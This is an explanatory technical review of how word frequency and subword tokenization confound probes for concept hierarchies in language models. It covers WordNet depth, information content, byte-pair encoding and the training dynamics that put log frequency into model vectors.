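# Word frequency and tokenization confounds in probing language models for concept hierarchies

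## Concept hierarchies, word frequency and subword tokens

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and researchers study those vectors to learn what information the model holds about words. One common method is probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier or regression, the probe, to predict a property of words from their vectors. Part of this work concerns concept hierarchies, the "is a" chains in which a beagle is a dog and a dog is an animal. It examines whether a model represents how general a concept is and where it belongs in such a chain.

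A probe may separate "animal" from "beagle", and do equally well on a few hundred similar pairs, even if the model does not encode generality. "Animal" is a far more common English word than "beagle", and the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it, may keep "animal" whole and cut "beagle" in two. A probe that had picked up only frequency, or only the number of pieces, would separate the two words just as well.

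Frequency and token count are confounds in probing for concept hierarchies. A confound is a variable that correlates with the property under study and could produce the same result by itself. A probe can use frequency in place of generality only if the general words in a researcher's list are more frequent than the specific ones and the vectors carry some information about frequency.

### WordNet and the measurement of generality

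To train a probe for generality, a researcher first needs a number for how general each word is. This number usually comes from WordNet, a lexical database that George Miller and colleagues began at Princeton in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one sense (Miller 1995, *WordNet*). Pointers link each synset to its hypernyms, the more general concepts directly above it, and to its hyponyms, the more specific ones below. A concept's depth is the number of "is a" steps between it and "entity", the synset at the top of the hierarchy.

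Depth correctly orders concepts on the same chain. Beagle lies below dog and dog below animal, whatever the distances between them. Depth becomes a problem when a probe has to predict it across the whole noun vocabulary, because one step does not cover a fixed amount of meaning. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, gave two examples from WordNet. The links from rabbit ears up to television antenna and from phytoplankton up to living thing each count as one step, but the first covers a tiny difference in meaning and the second an enormous one.

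Counting levels in a hierarchy overstates how specific a concept is more in biology than in most subjects. An early version of WordNet put Shetland pony eight steps below animal, with equid and odd-toed ungulate among the levels in between, while roadster was six steps below artifact and televangelist five below person. A Shetland pony doesn't seem to be a much more specific idea than a televangelist, but zoologists have named more of the intermediate levels.

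A synset can also have two parents, so its depth can depend on which path one follows. WordNet places dog under both canine and domestic animal. The path through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate reaches animal in seven steps, while the path through domestic animal takes two. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, needed a tree with one parent per concept, so they kept the parents that gave the greatest depth. That rule is sensible, but choosing the shortest path would have given them different depths to train on.

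Depth is a property of a word's sense, but the input to a probe is usually just the word. By Miller's count, about 17% of the words in WordNet had more than one sense. His example is "leaf", which can be a plant organ, a sheet of paper, or the hinged flap of a table. These senses have different hypernyms, but a corpus count of "leaf" combines them. The wrong sense can also distort similarity scores. Resnik's measure scored tobacco as more similar to horse (8.26) than to alcohol (7.63), because "horse" is old slang for heroin and WordNet therefore lists both tobacco and horse as narcotics. Nava and Wyart avoided such cases by dropping words that were ambiguous within their candidate set.

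Resnik addressed the uneven links by replacing step counting with information content. The information content of a concept c is −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability that a noun in a corpus names c or anything beneath it. Every occurrence of "dime" counts toward dime, coin, and everything above coin, so moving up the hierarchy never lowers a concept's probability or raises its information content. On 28 pairs of nouns, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of similarity, compared with 0.66 for step counting. The comparison was inconclusive because a logarithmic version of step counting then did better than information content on the same pairs but worse on a larger set.

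Using information content as a probe's label can introduce a word-frequency confound. Suppose a corpus contains "dog" 100 times, "animal" 50 times and "beagle" twice, with no other animal words. "Dog" is the most frequent word, but a concept's count also includes the words for concepts below it, so the concept counts are 2 for beagle, 102 for dog and 152 for animal, which is the order of generality. Concept frequency therefore differs from word frequency, except for concepts at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as beagle here, whose information content is the negative log frequency of the word plus a constant. A study that uses information content to measure generality has built frequency into the label, and its probe will track frequency for that reason alone.

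### Generality is not concreteness

Researchers use "abstract" for two largely unrelated properties. Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, studied pairs such as raven and bird, so by abstraction they meant generality. Resnik also called concepts higher in a taxonomy more abstract. Psychologists more often use the word for things that people can't see or touch.

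Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, separated concreteness from specificity. "Justice" is low and "banana" is high on their concreteness scale, while "furniture" is low and "rocking chair" is high on their specificity scale. Furniture is a very general category, but its members are physical objects. Crossing the two scales gave four groups, all of which contain words. Many mass nouns, for instance, are general and concrete, while many words for human creations and social institutions are specific and abstract. Bolognesi, in *Beyond concreteness*, defines specificity as a word's position in a conceptual hierarchy, so it is the opposite of generality as used here. Psycholinguistics has had a version of the same confound: she argues that psychologists have obtained mixed results on whether people process concrete words more easily because they overlooked specificity.

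The distinction matters for probes because the nouns near the top of WordNet include attribute, cognition, motive and relation as well as animal and artifact. A probe trained to separate nouns at the top from nouns at the bottom may end up detecting intangible things, even if the two groups are matched for frequency.

### How byte-pair encoding splits words

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text.

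Suppose a corpus contains "dog" ten times, "eagle" four times, "doe" twice and "beagle" once. The pair d‑o occurs in both "dog" and "doe", so its count is 12, the highest in the corpus, and the tokenizer merges it first. When pairs tie, the tokenizer merges the leftmost one.

| Merge | Pair and its count | dog (10) | eagle (4) | doe (2) | beagle (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | d·o·g | e·a·g·l·e | d·o·e | b·e·a·g·l·e |
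| 1 | d + o, 12 | do·g | e·a·g·l·e | do·e | b·e·a·g·l·e |
| 2 | do + g, 10 | dog | e·a·g·l·e | do·e | b·e·a·g·l·e |
| 3 | e + a, 5 | dog | ea·g·l·e | do·e | b·ea·g·l·e |
| 4 | ea + g, 5 | dog | eag·l·e | do·e | b·eag·l·e |
| 5 | eag + l, 5 | dog | eagl·e | do·e | b·eagl·e |
| 6 | eagl + e, 5 | dog | eagle | do·e | b·eagle |

After six merges, the two more common words, "dog" and "eagle", are single tokens, while the two rarer ones, "doe" and "beagle", are each split in two. "Dog" and "doe" both have three letters, so the difference comes from their frequency, not their length. The algorithm doesn't use meaning. It splits "beagle" into "b" and "eagle" because the two words share five letters, even though a beagle is a dog and an eagle is a bird.

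The token count of a word also depends on how many merges the developer runs. "Beagle" has four tokens after four merges and two after six, and with two more merges every word in this corpus would be a single token. A token count for "beagle" therefore means little without the name of the tokenizer. Small changes in a word's form can also affect the count. Regneri and colleagues found that the tokenizer of BERT, an early language model from Google, split some of the plural nouns in their test sentences, and they discarded those examples.

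A word's token count thus partly reflects, though only roughly, how frequent the word was in the text used to build the tokenizer. Token count is still a separate confound, because two words of equal frequency can differ in length and in the fragments they share with other words.

### Hidden states, probes and concept directions

Inside the model, each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for each token position. These vectors are the hidden states. They depend on context, so "dog" after "hot" has a different hidden state from "dog" after "stray". At the end of the stack the model compares the final hidden state with one stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability that token y comes next after context x is

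Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) the unembedding vector. The larger the dot product of the two vectors, the likelier the token.

Studies of hierarchy use both unembedding vectors and hidden states, which differ in how they handle words that the tokenizer splits. Each unembedding vector belongs to a single token, so "dog" may have one, but a word split into two tokens has none of its own. Hidden states exist for words of any length, but the researcher has to decide which token positions represent the word. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that include names such as Babe Ruth. They used the hidden state at the last token of the more specific name and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the more general one.

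A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading such vectors. Given a vector h, it computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. If the label is depth, the sum is the predicted depth; if the label is "general" or "specific", the sign of the sum gives the class. Results can depend heavily on the choice of label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The model encoded the board, but the first researchers had not tried the labels that matched its encoding.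 Similarly, a probe trained to predict depth may succeed because the vectors encode another property that varies with depth across the same words, and log frequency is an obvious candidate.

The concept direction for generality is the average vector of the general words minus the average vector of the specific words. A new word's score is the dot product of its vector with that direction. This method cannot isolate generality because the direction also includes whatever else differs on average between the two groups, including word frequency.

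The idea grew out of word pairs with a clean contrast, such as "king" and "queen", where subtracting the first word's vector from the second's gives a direction for gender. Even for such pairs, the results varied with the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogies of this type in one evaluation and under 30% on a larger benchmark. They conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

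*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2025) extends the approach to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. In the conference slides, the vectors for "tiger" and "dog" have a high dot product with the animal direction, while those for "flower" and "car" have a low one. Adding α times that direction to the final hidden state after "I have a" changes each possible next word's score by α times its dot product, so a positive α raises the scores of animal words relative to other words. The animal direction, which groups "dog" with "tiger", differs from a direction for generality, which would have to group "animal" with "vehicle".

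A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. Saying that a model encodes a property means only that the property can be recovered from its vectors. Sakata and colleagues recovered the correct parents of organisms from Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, with 80% accuracy. When they pushed the hidden states along the same directions to make the model predict a different parent, they succeeded only 12% of the time.

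### Level, direction and parent claims

"The model represents the hierarchy" can mean at least three things, and the confounds threaten them to different degrees.

A level claim is that one can tell from a single concept's vector how high the concept stands in the hierarchy, for example that "beagle" is low and "animal" is high. A direction claim is that one can tell which of two concepts is more general, for example that "bird" is more general than "raven". "Direction" here means the direction of the "is a" relation, not a direction in vector space. A parent claim is about which branch a concept belongs to, for example that a robin is a bird and not a fish.

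Log frequency alone can easily produce what looks like evidence for a level claim or a direction claim. Frequency lists often use the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words, so a word with 100,000 occurrences per billion scores 5. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that "animal", "bird" and "fish" score about 5, "robin" and "trout" score 3.7, and "beagle" scores 3. A cutoff of 4.5 correctly separates the general words from the specific ones, which looks like evidence for a level claim. The rule "the more frequent word is the hypernym" is right for robin and bird, trout and fish, and beagle and animal, which looks like evidence for a direction claim. Neither rule uses the words' meanings, and both fail on pairs such as "canine" and "dog", where the more general word is rarer. Such pairs are therefore valuable for testing whether a result reflects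 more than frequency.

A further weakness of the direction claim is that any score for level can be used to predict direction, by calling the higher-scoring word the hypernym. This procedure puts "person" above "raven" just as it puts "animal" above "raven", though a raven is not a person. Regneri and colleagues built a set of false pairs of this sort, in which the wrong hypernym is at the same level as the right one, and noted that this also controls indirectly for frequency.

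Word frequency alone is not enough to identify a word's parent. "Robin" and "trout" both have a frequency score of 3.7, so any rule that uses only that score, however complicated, must assign them the same parent and will be wrong about at least one of them. Token count has the same limitation, and it takes fewer distinct values. Placing robins among birds and trout among fish requires information that differs between branches at the same level.

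Nava and Wyart make this separation mathematically precise. They considered an idealised tree in which words that are closer together occur near each other more often in text, and derived the main axes along which the resulting word vectors vary. A word's position on the first axis depends only on its depth in the tree. Later axes separate the branches, in their example first plants from animals and then, lower down, birds from fish. A probe that found only the first axis would do well at predicting level and direction but would be useless for identifying parents.

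Sakata and colleagues checked for something like this in real models. They fitted their method on correct child-parent pairs, then shuffled the parent labels at test time among concepts of the same domain and depth. A method that had captured only the difference between levels would score about equally badly with true and shuffled parents. Across four models, accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.84 with true labels and below 0.02 with shuffled labels.

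Claims about a word's parent are safer, but they can still be confounded. If most of the test words have the same parent, always guessing that parent scores well. If the candidate parents are dog breeds and dinosaurs, token count alone will get many right, since names like "pachycephalosaurus" split into many tokens. The tokens themselves can also reveal the parent, regardless of how many there are. For example, Miller gives "sugar maple" as a hyponym of "maple". If the tokenizer keeps "maple" whole, a researcher who takes the hidden state at the last token of "sugar maple" is taking it at the parent's own name.

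## Evidence from corpora and dictionaries: specific words are often rarer and longer

Researchers can use word counts and WordNet, without a language model, to check whether general words are more frequent than specific ones. They tend to be, but the association is far from perfect. Specific words also tend to be longer, but this difference mostly disappears when phrases and compounds are excluded.

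### Guessing the hypernym from frequency

*More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021) studies the task of picking the hypernym from two words in an "is a" relation, such as "fish" and "cod". Picking the more frequent word was right for 73.19% of WordNet pairs without compounds, compared with 50% for random guessing.

For a direction claim, the baseline on pairs like these is therefore about 73%, not 50%. A probe that scores 70% does worse than always choosing the more frequent word as the hypernym. In the other 27% or so of pairs, such as "canine" and "dog", the hypernym is the rarer word. The 73% figure is only indirectly relevant to level claims, which also compare words from different chains, such as "vehicle" and "beagle".

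Picking the shorter word as the hypernym did much worse, getting 47.26% right on the same WordNet pairs, slightly below chance. On BLESS, a set of noun pairs for evaluating word vectors, it got only 23.19% right, so picking the longer word would have worked much better. The rule worked well only for compounds, where it got 94.65% right.

### Hypernymy measures that track frequency

Bott and colleagues focused mainly on formulas that predict hypernyms from co-occurrence counts, without labelled examples. These formulas start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. The weight w_u(c) records how strongly word u is associated with context c.

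WeedsPrec and invCL rest on the idea that a hypernym can appear wherever its hyponym can. If "cod" occurs near "swim", so should "fish", but "fish" should also have contexts that "cod" lacks. WeedsPrec is the share of u's context weight that falls on contexts v also has:

WeedsPrec(u, v) = Σ w_u(c) over contexts shared with v ÷ Σ w_u(c) over all contexts of u.

If WeedsPrec(u, v) is larger than WeedsPrec(v, u), the prediction is that v is the hypernym. The other measure, invCL, also rewards v for having context weight that u lacks. It first computes a degree of inclusion,

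CL(u, v) = Σ min(w_u(c), w_v(c)) ÷ Σ w_u(c),

and then combines the two directions:

invCL(u, v) = √( CL(u, v) × (1 − CL(v, u)) ).

SLQS Row uses entropy, which is high when a word's occurrences are spread evenly over many contexts. If H(u) is the entropy of u's row, then SLQS Row(u, v) = 1 − H(u)/H(v), and a positive score marks v as the hypernym. Second-order SLQS has the same form but replaces each word's entropy with the median entropy of the contexts most strongly associated with that word. This assumes that general words occur with general contexts.

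An invented example shows how frequency gets into these scores. Suppose a corpus contains "dog" 100 times, and someone relabels ten of those occurrences, picked at random, as "dog2". The two words now mean exactly the same thing, so neither is the hypernym. Say the 90 remaining occurrences of "dog" have the contexts bark (36), walk (27), leash (18), vet (7) and sled (2), while the ten of "dog2" have bark (4), walk (3), leash (2) and vet (1). With raw counts as weights, the scores are:

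| Measure | u = dog2, v = dog | u = dog, v = dog2 | Predicted hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedsPrec | 10/10 = 1.00 | 88/90 = 0.98 | dog |
| invCL | √(1 × 0.89) = 0.94 | √(0.11 × 0) = 0 | dog |
| SLQS Row | 1 − 1.85/1.92 = 0.04 | 1 − 1.92/1.85 = −0.04 | dog |
| Second-order SLQS, top three contexts | 0 | 0 | neither |

WeedsPrec, invCL and SLQS Row all label the more frequent word as the hypernym. "dog2" occurs only ten times and never in the rare context "sled", so its contexts look like a subset of those of "dog". Second-order SLQS gives a tie because both words have the same three top contexts. In a real corpus, frequency will still have some effect on second-order SLQS because common context words tend to have higher entropy, but the word's own count matters much less.

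The measures split the same way on the real data. In English and German, WeedsPrec, invCL and SLQS Row made predictions that overlapped strongly with one another and correlated highly with those of the frequency rule. Second-order SLQS was less accurate, at 65.05% on the WordNet pairs without compounds, but it correctly classified some pairs that the others got wrong.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because two methods that score 73.19% and 65.05% on the same pairs could agree on anywhere from 38% to 92% of them. Measuring their agreement requires comparing their answers pair by pair, and a probe can be compared with the frequency rule in the same way. A probe that fails mostly on pairs with a rare hypernym is probably using frequency, even if its overall score is high.

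### When rare words look general

Frequency usually makes rare words look specific, but the bias can also run the other way. Henderson (2017), in *Learning Word Embeddings for Hyponymy with Entailment-Based Distributional Semantics*, trained word vectors in which each coordinate represents a feature that may be known or unknown. Knowing that something is a cat tells you more than knowing that it is an animal, so "animal" should leave more features unknown. If p_i is the probability that feature i is known given the word, the word's abstractness score is

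½ Σ log(1 − p_i).

The score is always negative, and it is closest to zero for words that reveal the least.

Six of the ten words initially ranked as most abstract occurred fewer than 300 times in the training text, half a billion words of Wikipedia (below about 2.8 on the Zipf scale). The six were "submissiveness", "implementer", "overdraft", "ruminant", "warplane" and "londoner", all of which Henderson considered specific in meaning. None of the ten least abstract words was rare.

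This is probably because a few hundred occurrences do not teach a model much about a word. If a score is based on missing information, a word the model has barely learned can look as general as one that really is general. Henderson treated the rare words as noise and ranked only words above the 300 cutoff, which put "something" and "anything" at the top. Even with the cutoff, "primate" still ranked among the least abstract words, presumably because it appears in very specific contexts on Wikipedia.

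These vectors achieved 69.6% accuracy on a hypernym detection test that included reversed hypernym pairs, the best result among the unsupervised methods compared. A method can therefore do well on such a test even if word frequency biases its generality score, and researchers cannot assume that this bias favours common words.

### Frequency and the basic level

Words do not always become more frequent along a chain from specific to general. Brown (1958), in *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, pointed out that "dog" had a much higher count in a standard list of printed English than the more specific "boxer" or the more general "quadruped". Frequency peaks in the middle of this chain but higher up in the one for fruit, where "fruit" is more frequent than "apple", "banana" or "pineapple".

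In psychology, the basic level is the level at which people prefer to name things. For example, people say "chair" more readily than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, showed students pictures of 54 objects from nine taxonomies and asked them to write down the names. Of 1,618 answers, 1,595 were basic-level names.

Basic-level words may not be the most frequent ones in text. In the same study, Rosch and colleagues compared the corpus frequencies of basic-level names with those of the more general names above them. In nine of 15 comparisons the more general name was more frequent, though people almost never used it to name a picture. Brown had already explained how this can happen. How often a word appears in print differs from how often people use it to name a particular thing. For example, "thing" is a very common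 word, but few people would call a dime a thing.

In Corter and Gluck (1992), by contrast, basic-level names tend to be shorter and more frequent than names above or below them. The frequency rule would have got only 60% of the fifteen comparisons right. This suggests that the confound may be weaker for pairs like "furniture" and "chair" than the WordNet average implies, but fifteen comparisons are too few to settle the matter.

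The basic level also falls at different depths in different parts of WordNet. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2019), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, took 518 synsets for hand tools, edible fruit and musical instruments, and two of the researchers judged which were basic-level. The team then trained a classifier to predict these judgements from nine features. Depth was the most useful feature overall, frequency was second, and the length of the synset's shortest word was fifth.

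Hollink and colleagues' classifier was less accurate when they trained it on two subject areas and tested it on the third. Its accuracy, averaged over basic-level and other synsets, was then between 0.62 and 0.69, compared with a median of 0.84 when the training data included all three areas. Dividing depth and the other structural features by their average in each area raised the scores to 0.84 for tools, 0.82 for fruit and 0.68 for music. Doing the same with frequency did not help. Frequencies thus seem comparable across areas without this adjustment, but depths do not. The relation between depth and frequency can therefore change with the concepts chosen for a probe, even inside WordNet.

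Text also contains signs of generality that do not depend on how often a word occurs. Choe and Papafragou (2025) compared frequency-matched groups of general and basic-level nouns from the same domain in speech to children. The general nouns occurred more often as plurals, with quantifiers, in "wh-" phrases and after expressions like "kind of". A language model could learn generality from contexts like these, so a probe may detect more than frequency even when the frequency confound is strong.

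### Word length and phrases

The linguist George Zipf observed in the 1930s that frequent words tend to be short. In the usual formulation, a word's length is proportional to −log p(w), where p(w) is its probability in text. *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Wikipedia text in 13 languages, using the 25,000 most frequent words in each. In every language, frequency predicted word length with less error than two predictors based on surprisal, the negative log probability of a word in its context.

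English was an exception on another test. The rank correlation between length and negative log frequency was only 0.09, while the correlation between length and average surprisal was 0.21. Frequency therefore only weakly predicts length among fairly common English words, and a researcher who matches such words for frequency cannot assume that their lengths match too.

The tokenizer accounted for part of the gap. Pimentel and colleagues calculated the surprisal of a split word by adding up the surprisals of its pieces. Longer words usually have more pieces, so errors in the estimates can accumulate with length. When they retrained their models on a vocabulary of whole words, the correlation for average surprisal in English fell from 0.21 to 0.14.

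Frequency estimates have the same problem if they come from token counts. The small corpus from the byte-pair encoding example has 17 words, which become 20 tokens after six merges. The table gives each word's surprisal in bits, ignoring context, calculated first from whole-word counts and then by adding up the surprisals of its tokens.

| Word | Count | From word counts | Tokens | From token counts |
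|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 0.77 | dog | 1.00 |
| eagle | 4 | 2.09 | eagle | 2.00 |
| doe | 2 | 3.09 | do·e | 3.32 + 3.32 = 6.64 |
| beagle | 1 | 4.09 | b·eagle | 4.32 + 2.00 = 6.32 |

"Doe" is twice as common as "beagle", but the token-based estimate ranks it as rarer. The estimate also moves both split words far from "eagle". In the Wikipedia data, Pimentel and colleagues found that estimating frequency from tokens raised the correlation between frequency and length. A control based on such an estimate mixes frequency with token count and may rank words in the wrong order of frequency.

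People often name a specific concept by putting a modifier in front of a more general word, as in "sports car". Of the 54 specific names that Rosch and colleagues used, 53 were phrases of this kind; the exception was "Levis". Independently of Zipf's law, such a phrase is always longer than the general word it contains. It also can't be more frequent, because every occurrence of "sports car" is also an occurrence of "car".

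In American Sign Language, Rosch and colleagues found established signs or sign combinations for 90% of the basic-level categories of objects such as tools and furniture, but for only 8% of the more specific categories. Many specific concepts have no short name, so a word list that covers them will contain many phrases. A probe could do well on such a list by treating names with several tokens as more specific. Excluding phrases and compounds removes this shortcut, and the length rule's poor results on the remaining WordNet pairs suggest that character length is then a weak cue to specificity.

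Token count could still be a problem for single words. Tokenizers generally keep frequent words whole, and hypernyms tend to be more frequent than their hyponyms, so token count may follow generality more closely than character length does. Nobody seems to have published token counts by WordNet depth for any tokenizer. The general size of this confound is unknown, so researchers have to measure it for their own word list and tokenizer.

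### Defining specificity by frequency

Some research defines specificity by rarity, so the link between them is true by definition. To improve searches in document collections, Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed treating a term as more specific the fewer documents it applies to, and giving more weight to matches on rarer terms. This differs from the ordinary sense of specificity, in which "tea" is a more specific index term than "beverage" because its meaning is more detailed.

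Her weight for a term that occurs in n of N documents was f(N) − f(n) + 1, where f is the base-2 logarithm rounded up to a whole number. This is an early form of what is now called inverse document frequency. For a collection of 200 documents, f(N) is 8. A term that occurs in 90 of them has f(n) = 7 and a weight of 2, while a term that occurs in three has f(n) = 2 and a weight of 7.

Suppose the term with 90 occurrences is "dog" and the one with three is "canine". By this definition, "canine" is far more specific than "dog", although it also covers wolves and foxes. Spärck Jones expected that vaguer terms would usually be used more often, but noted that frequent terms were not always general. This did not matter for retrieval, where the weights clearly improved results on all three of her test collections.

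A study that probes for generality using inverse document frequency as the label is circular. Matching words on document frequency cannot fix this, because words that occur in the same number of documents all have the same label, leaving the probe nothing to predict.

Resnik's information content measure is only partly circular, because a concept's count includes all the words below it in the hierarchy. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 noun occurrences, and its only words for canines are "canine" (3 times), "dog" (100), "wolf" (20) and "beagle" (2). Dog and wolf are directly below canine, and beagle is below dog.

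| Concept | Word count | −log₂ of word probability | Count with everything below | Information content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canine | 3 | 8.38 | 125 | 3.00 |
| dog | 100 | 3.32 | 102 | 3.29 |
| wolf | 20 | 5.64 | 20 | 5.64 |
| beagle | 2 | 8.97 | 2 | 8.97 |

Word frequency alone makes "canine" look nearly as specific as "beagle". Information content corrects this and ranks canine as more general than dog. But it also makes wolf 2.35 bits more specific than dog, though both are one step below canine. Almost all of that difference arises because dogs come up more often than wolves in the corpus, and it would shrink or reverse in a corpus about wildlife.

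If a researcher matched concepts for word frequency, all those at the bottom of the hierarchy would have the same information content, and only concepts with others below them could still differ. Information content can support a claim about generality within a single chain, but across branches it depends on both a concept's place in the hierarchy and how much people write about its subject.

The counts can also be unreliable for rare words. Resnik took his counts from a corpus of one million words, in which many nouns would occur only once or twice. One more occurrence can then lower the information content of a concept at the bottom of the hierarchy by one bit, more than three times the difference between canine and dog in the table.

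## Theory: how frequency and token count reach a probe

Training a model to predict the next token encodes word frequency in its vectors. Token count affects the probe's input later, when a researcher chooses which vector represents a word the tokenizer has split.

### How training moves an unembedding vector

The model's score for each token y is the dot product λ(x)ᵀγ(y), which the softmax function turns into a probability. The training loss at each position is −log Pr(y* | x), where y* is the token that came next in the text. Training repeatedly shifts each vector against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the gradient for an unembedding vector, which in the notation used here is

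∂L/∂γ(y) = (Pr(y | x) − 1[y = y*]) λ(x),

where 1[y = y*] equals 1 if y came next and 0 otherwise. If y did come next, its vector moves toward the hidden state λ(x), in proportion to 1 − Pr(y | x). At every other position it moves away from the hidden state, in proportion to Pr(y | x).

Suppose "animal" has a Zipf score of 5 and "beagle" a score of 3, and both are single tokens. In a million words of text, training pulls the vector for "animal" toward a context 100 times and pushes it away 999,900 times, while it pulls the vector for "beagle" once and pushes it away 999,999 times. Each push is tiny because the model rarely gives either word much probability. A vector comes to match the contexts that suit its word through the pulls, and "beagle" gets a hundredth as many as "animal".

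The imbalance is just as large for the input vectors. The model looks up a token's input vector when it reads that token, so the vector gets a gradient only from text containing the token. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the squared gradients for a token that occurs once in the training data add up to at most a hundred-thousandth of the total for a token that occurs about a million times.

The vectors of rare words also drift together during training. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a small model on Wikipedia text and found that the vectors of the rarest fifth of the vocabulary separated from the rest early in training. When they repeated the training with those rare vectors frozen at their random starting values, a measure of how evenly the whole vocabulary's vectors spread over all directions, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.293 to 0.739.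 Most of the unevenness came from the part of the gradient that updates rare words in contexts where the next token is not rare. These updates depend little on what a rare word means, so "beagle" and "overdraft" get nearly the same ones, and their vectors can end up sharing a direction just because both words are rare.

### Why the scores contain log frequency

A model that predicts well has to use frequency in its scores. Write p(y) for the overall frequency of token y. Then

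log Pr(y | x) = log p(y) + log [Pr(y | x) / p(y)].

The last term says how much the context x raises or lowers the chance of y compared with its usual level. Since log Pr(y | x) is the score minus a quantity that is the same for every token, the score itself must be

λ(x)ᵀγ(y) = log p(y) + log [Pr(y | x) / p(y)] + a constant for that context.

The context "she was petting the" might make "animal" and "beagle" each fifty times likelier than usual. "Animal" is a hundred times more common overall, so it would still be a hundred times likelier than "beagle" here, and its score would have to be higher by ln 100, or about 4.6.

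The vectors can supply this difference if all hidden states share a fixed component m and every unembedding vector satisfies mᵀγ(y) ≈ log p(y). Frequency is then a direction in the space of unembedding vectors, and a linear probe can read it by using m as its weights. The equation does not require this, because the model could instead add each token's log frequency to its score as a separate bias.

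Some models have an output bias, a list of numbers added to the tokens' scores regardless of context. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) tested whether translation models use this bias to store token frequency. Early in training, the models predicted roughly the overall token frequencies in every context, which is the best guess for a model that hasn't learned to use context. Yet the output bias barely moved from its starting values, so the models had stored frequency in other parameters. When Meister and colleagues set the bias to the log frequencies before training, the rest of the model stopped favouring common tokens and slightly favoured rare ones. How much frequency information a probe can find in the vectors therefore depends partly on how the developer built and initialised the model.

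GPT-2 has no output bias, but just before scoring it rescales the hidden state and adds a fixed learned vector, which could serve as m. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) reports that, in the smallest GPT-2, the dot product of this vector with each word's unembedding vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. Removing the vector made the model predict rare words more often and common words less often. It also raised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and the corpus frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83.

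In the two largest GPT-2 models, the same removal raised the divergence only to 0.17. The larger models' scores must still include log frequency, so it presumably comes from elsewhere. A researcher who wants to remove frequency from a current model's vectors can't assume that this one fixed vector captures it.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT's final hidden states were nearly orthogonal to the frequency direction before the model added the fixed vector. The average absolute cosine was 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions in a space of the same size. This suggests that this form of the confound is a greater risk for studies of unembedding vectors than for studies of hidden states.

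The relevant word frequencies are those in the model's training text, including text from any later training. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the correlation with word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. A general frequency list may therefore understate how much frequency information a specialised model's vectors contain.

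Models also adjust the frequency part of their scores from one context to the next. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pythia 410M, an open model with a public training corpus, has neurons in its last layer that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to its log frequency. The less certain the model is, the closer its predictions tend to be to plain token frequencies. If the model's certainty about what comes next typically differs between specific and general nouns, a probe on final hidden states could detect that difference instead of generality.

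### Frequency effects from the optimizer

With plain gradient descent, a token's score stops drifting when the model's average predicted probability for it equals its frequency. Developers train most language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. For a rare token, this average is highest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the update that raises the token's score. As the average decays, Adam enlarges the many small updates that lower the score until the token appears again.

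Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, works out the effect for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, in a model that ignores context. If a token appears at regular intervals, its predicted probability settles at a fraction of its true frequency, approximately

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)),

where κ is the number of training steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer averages. The fraction is 0.77 at κ = 1 and 0.03 at κ = 10. Changing the learning rate does not affect it. In simulations where tokens arrived at random, as they do in real text, the shortfall at high κ was larger still.

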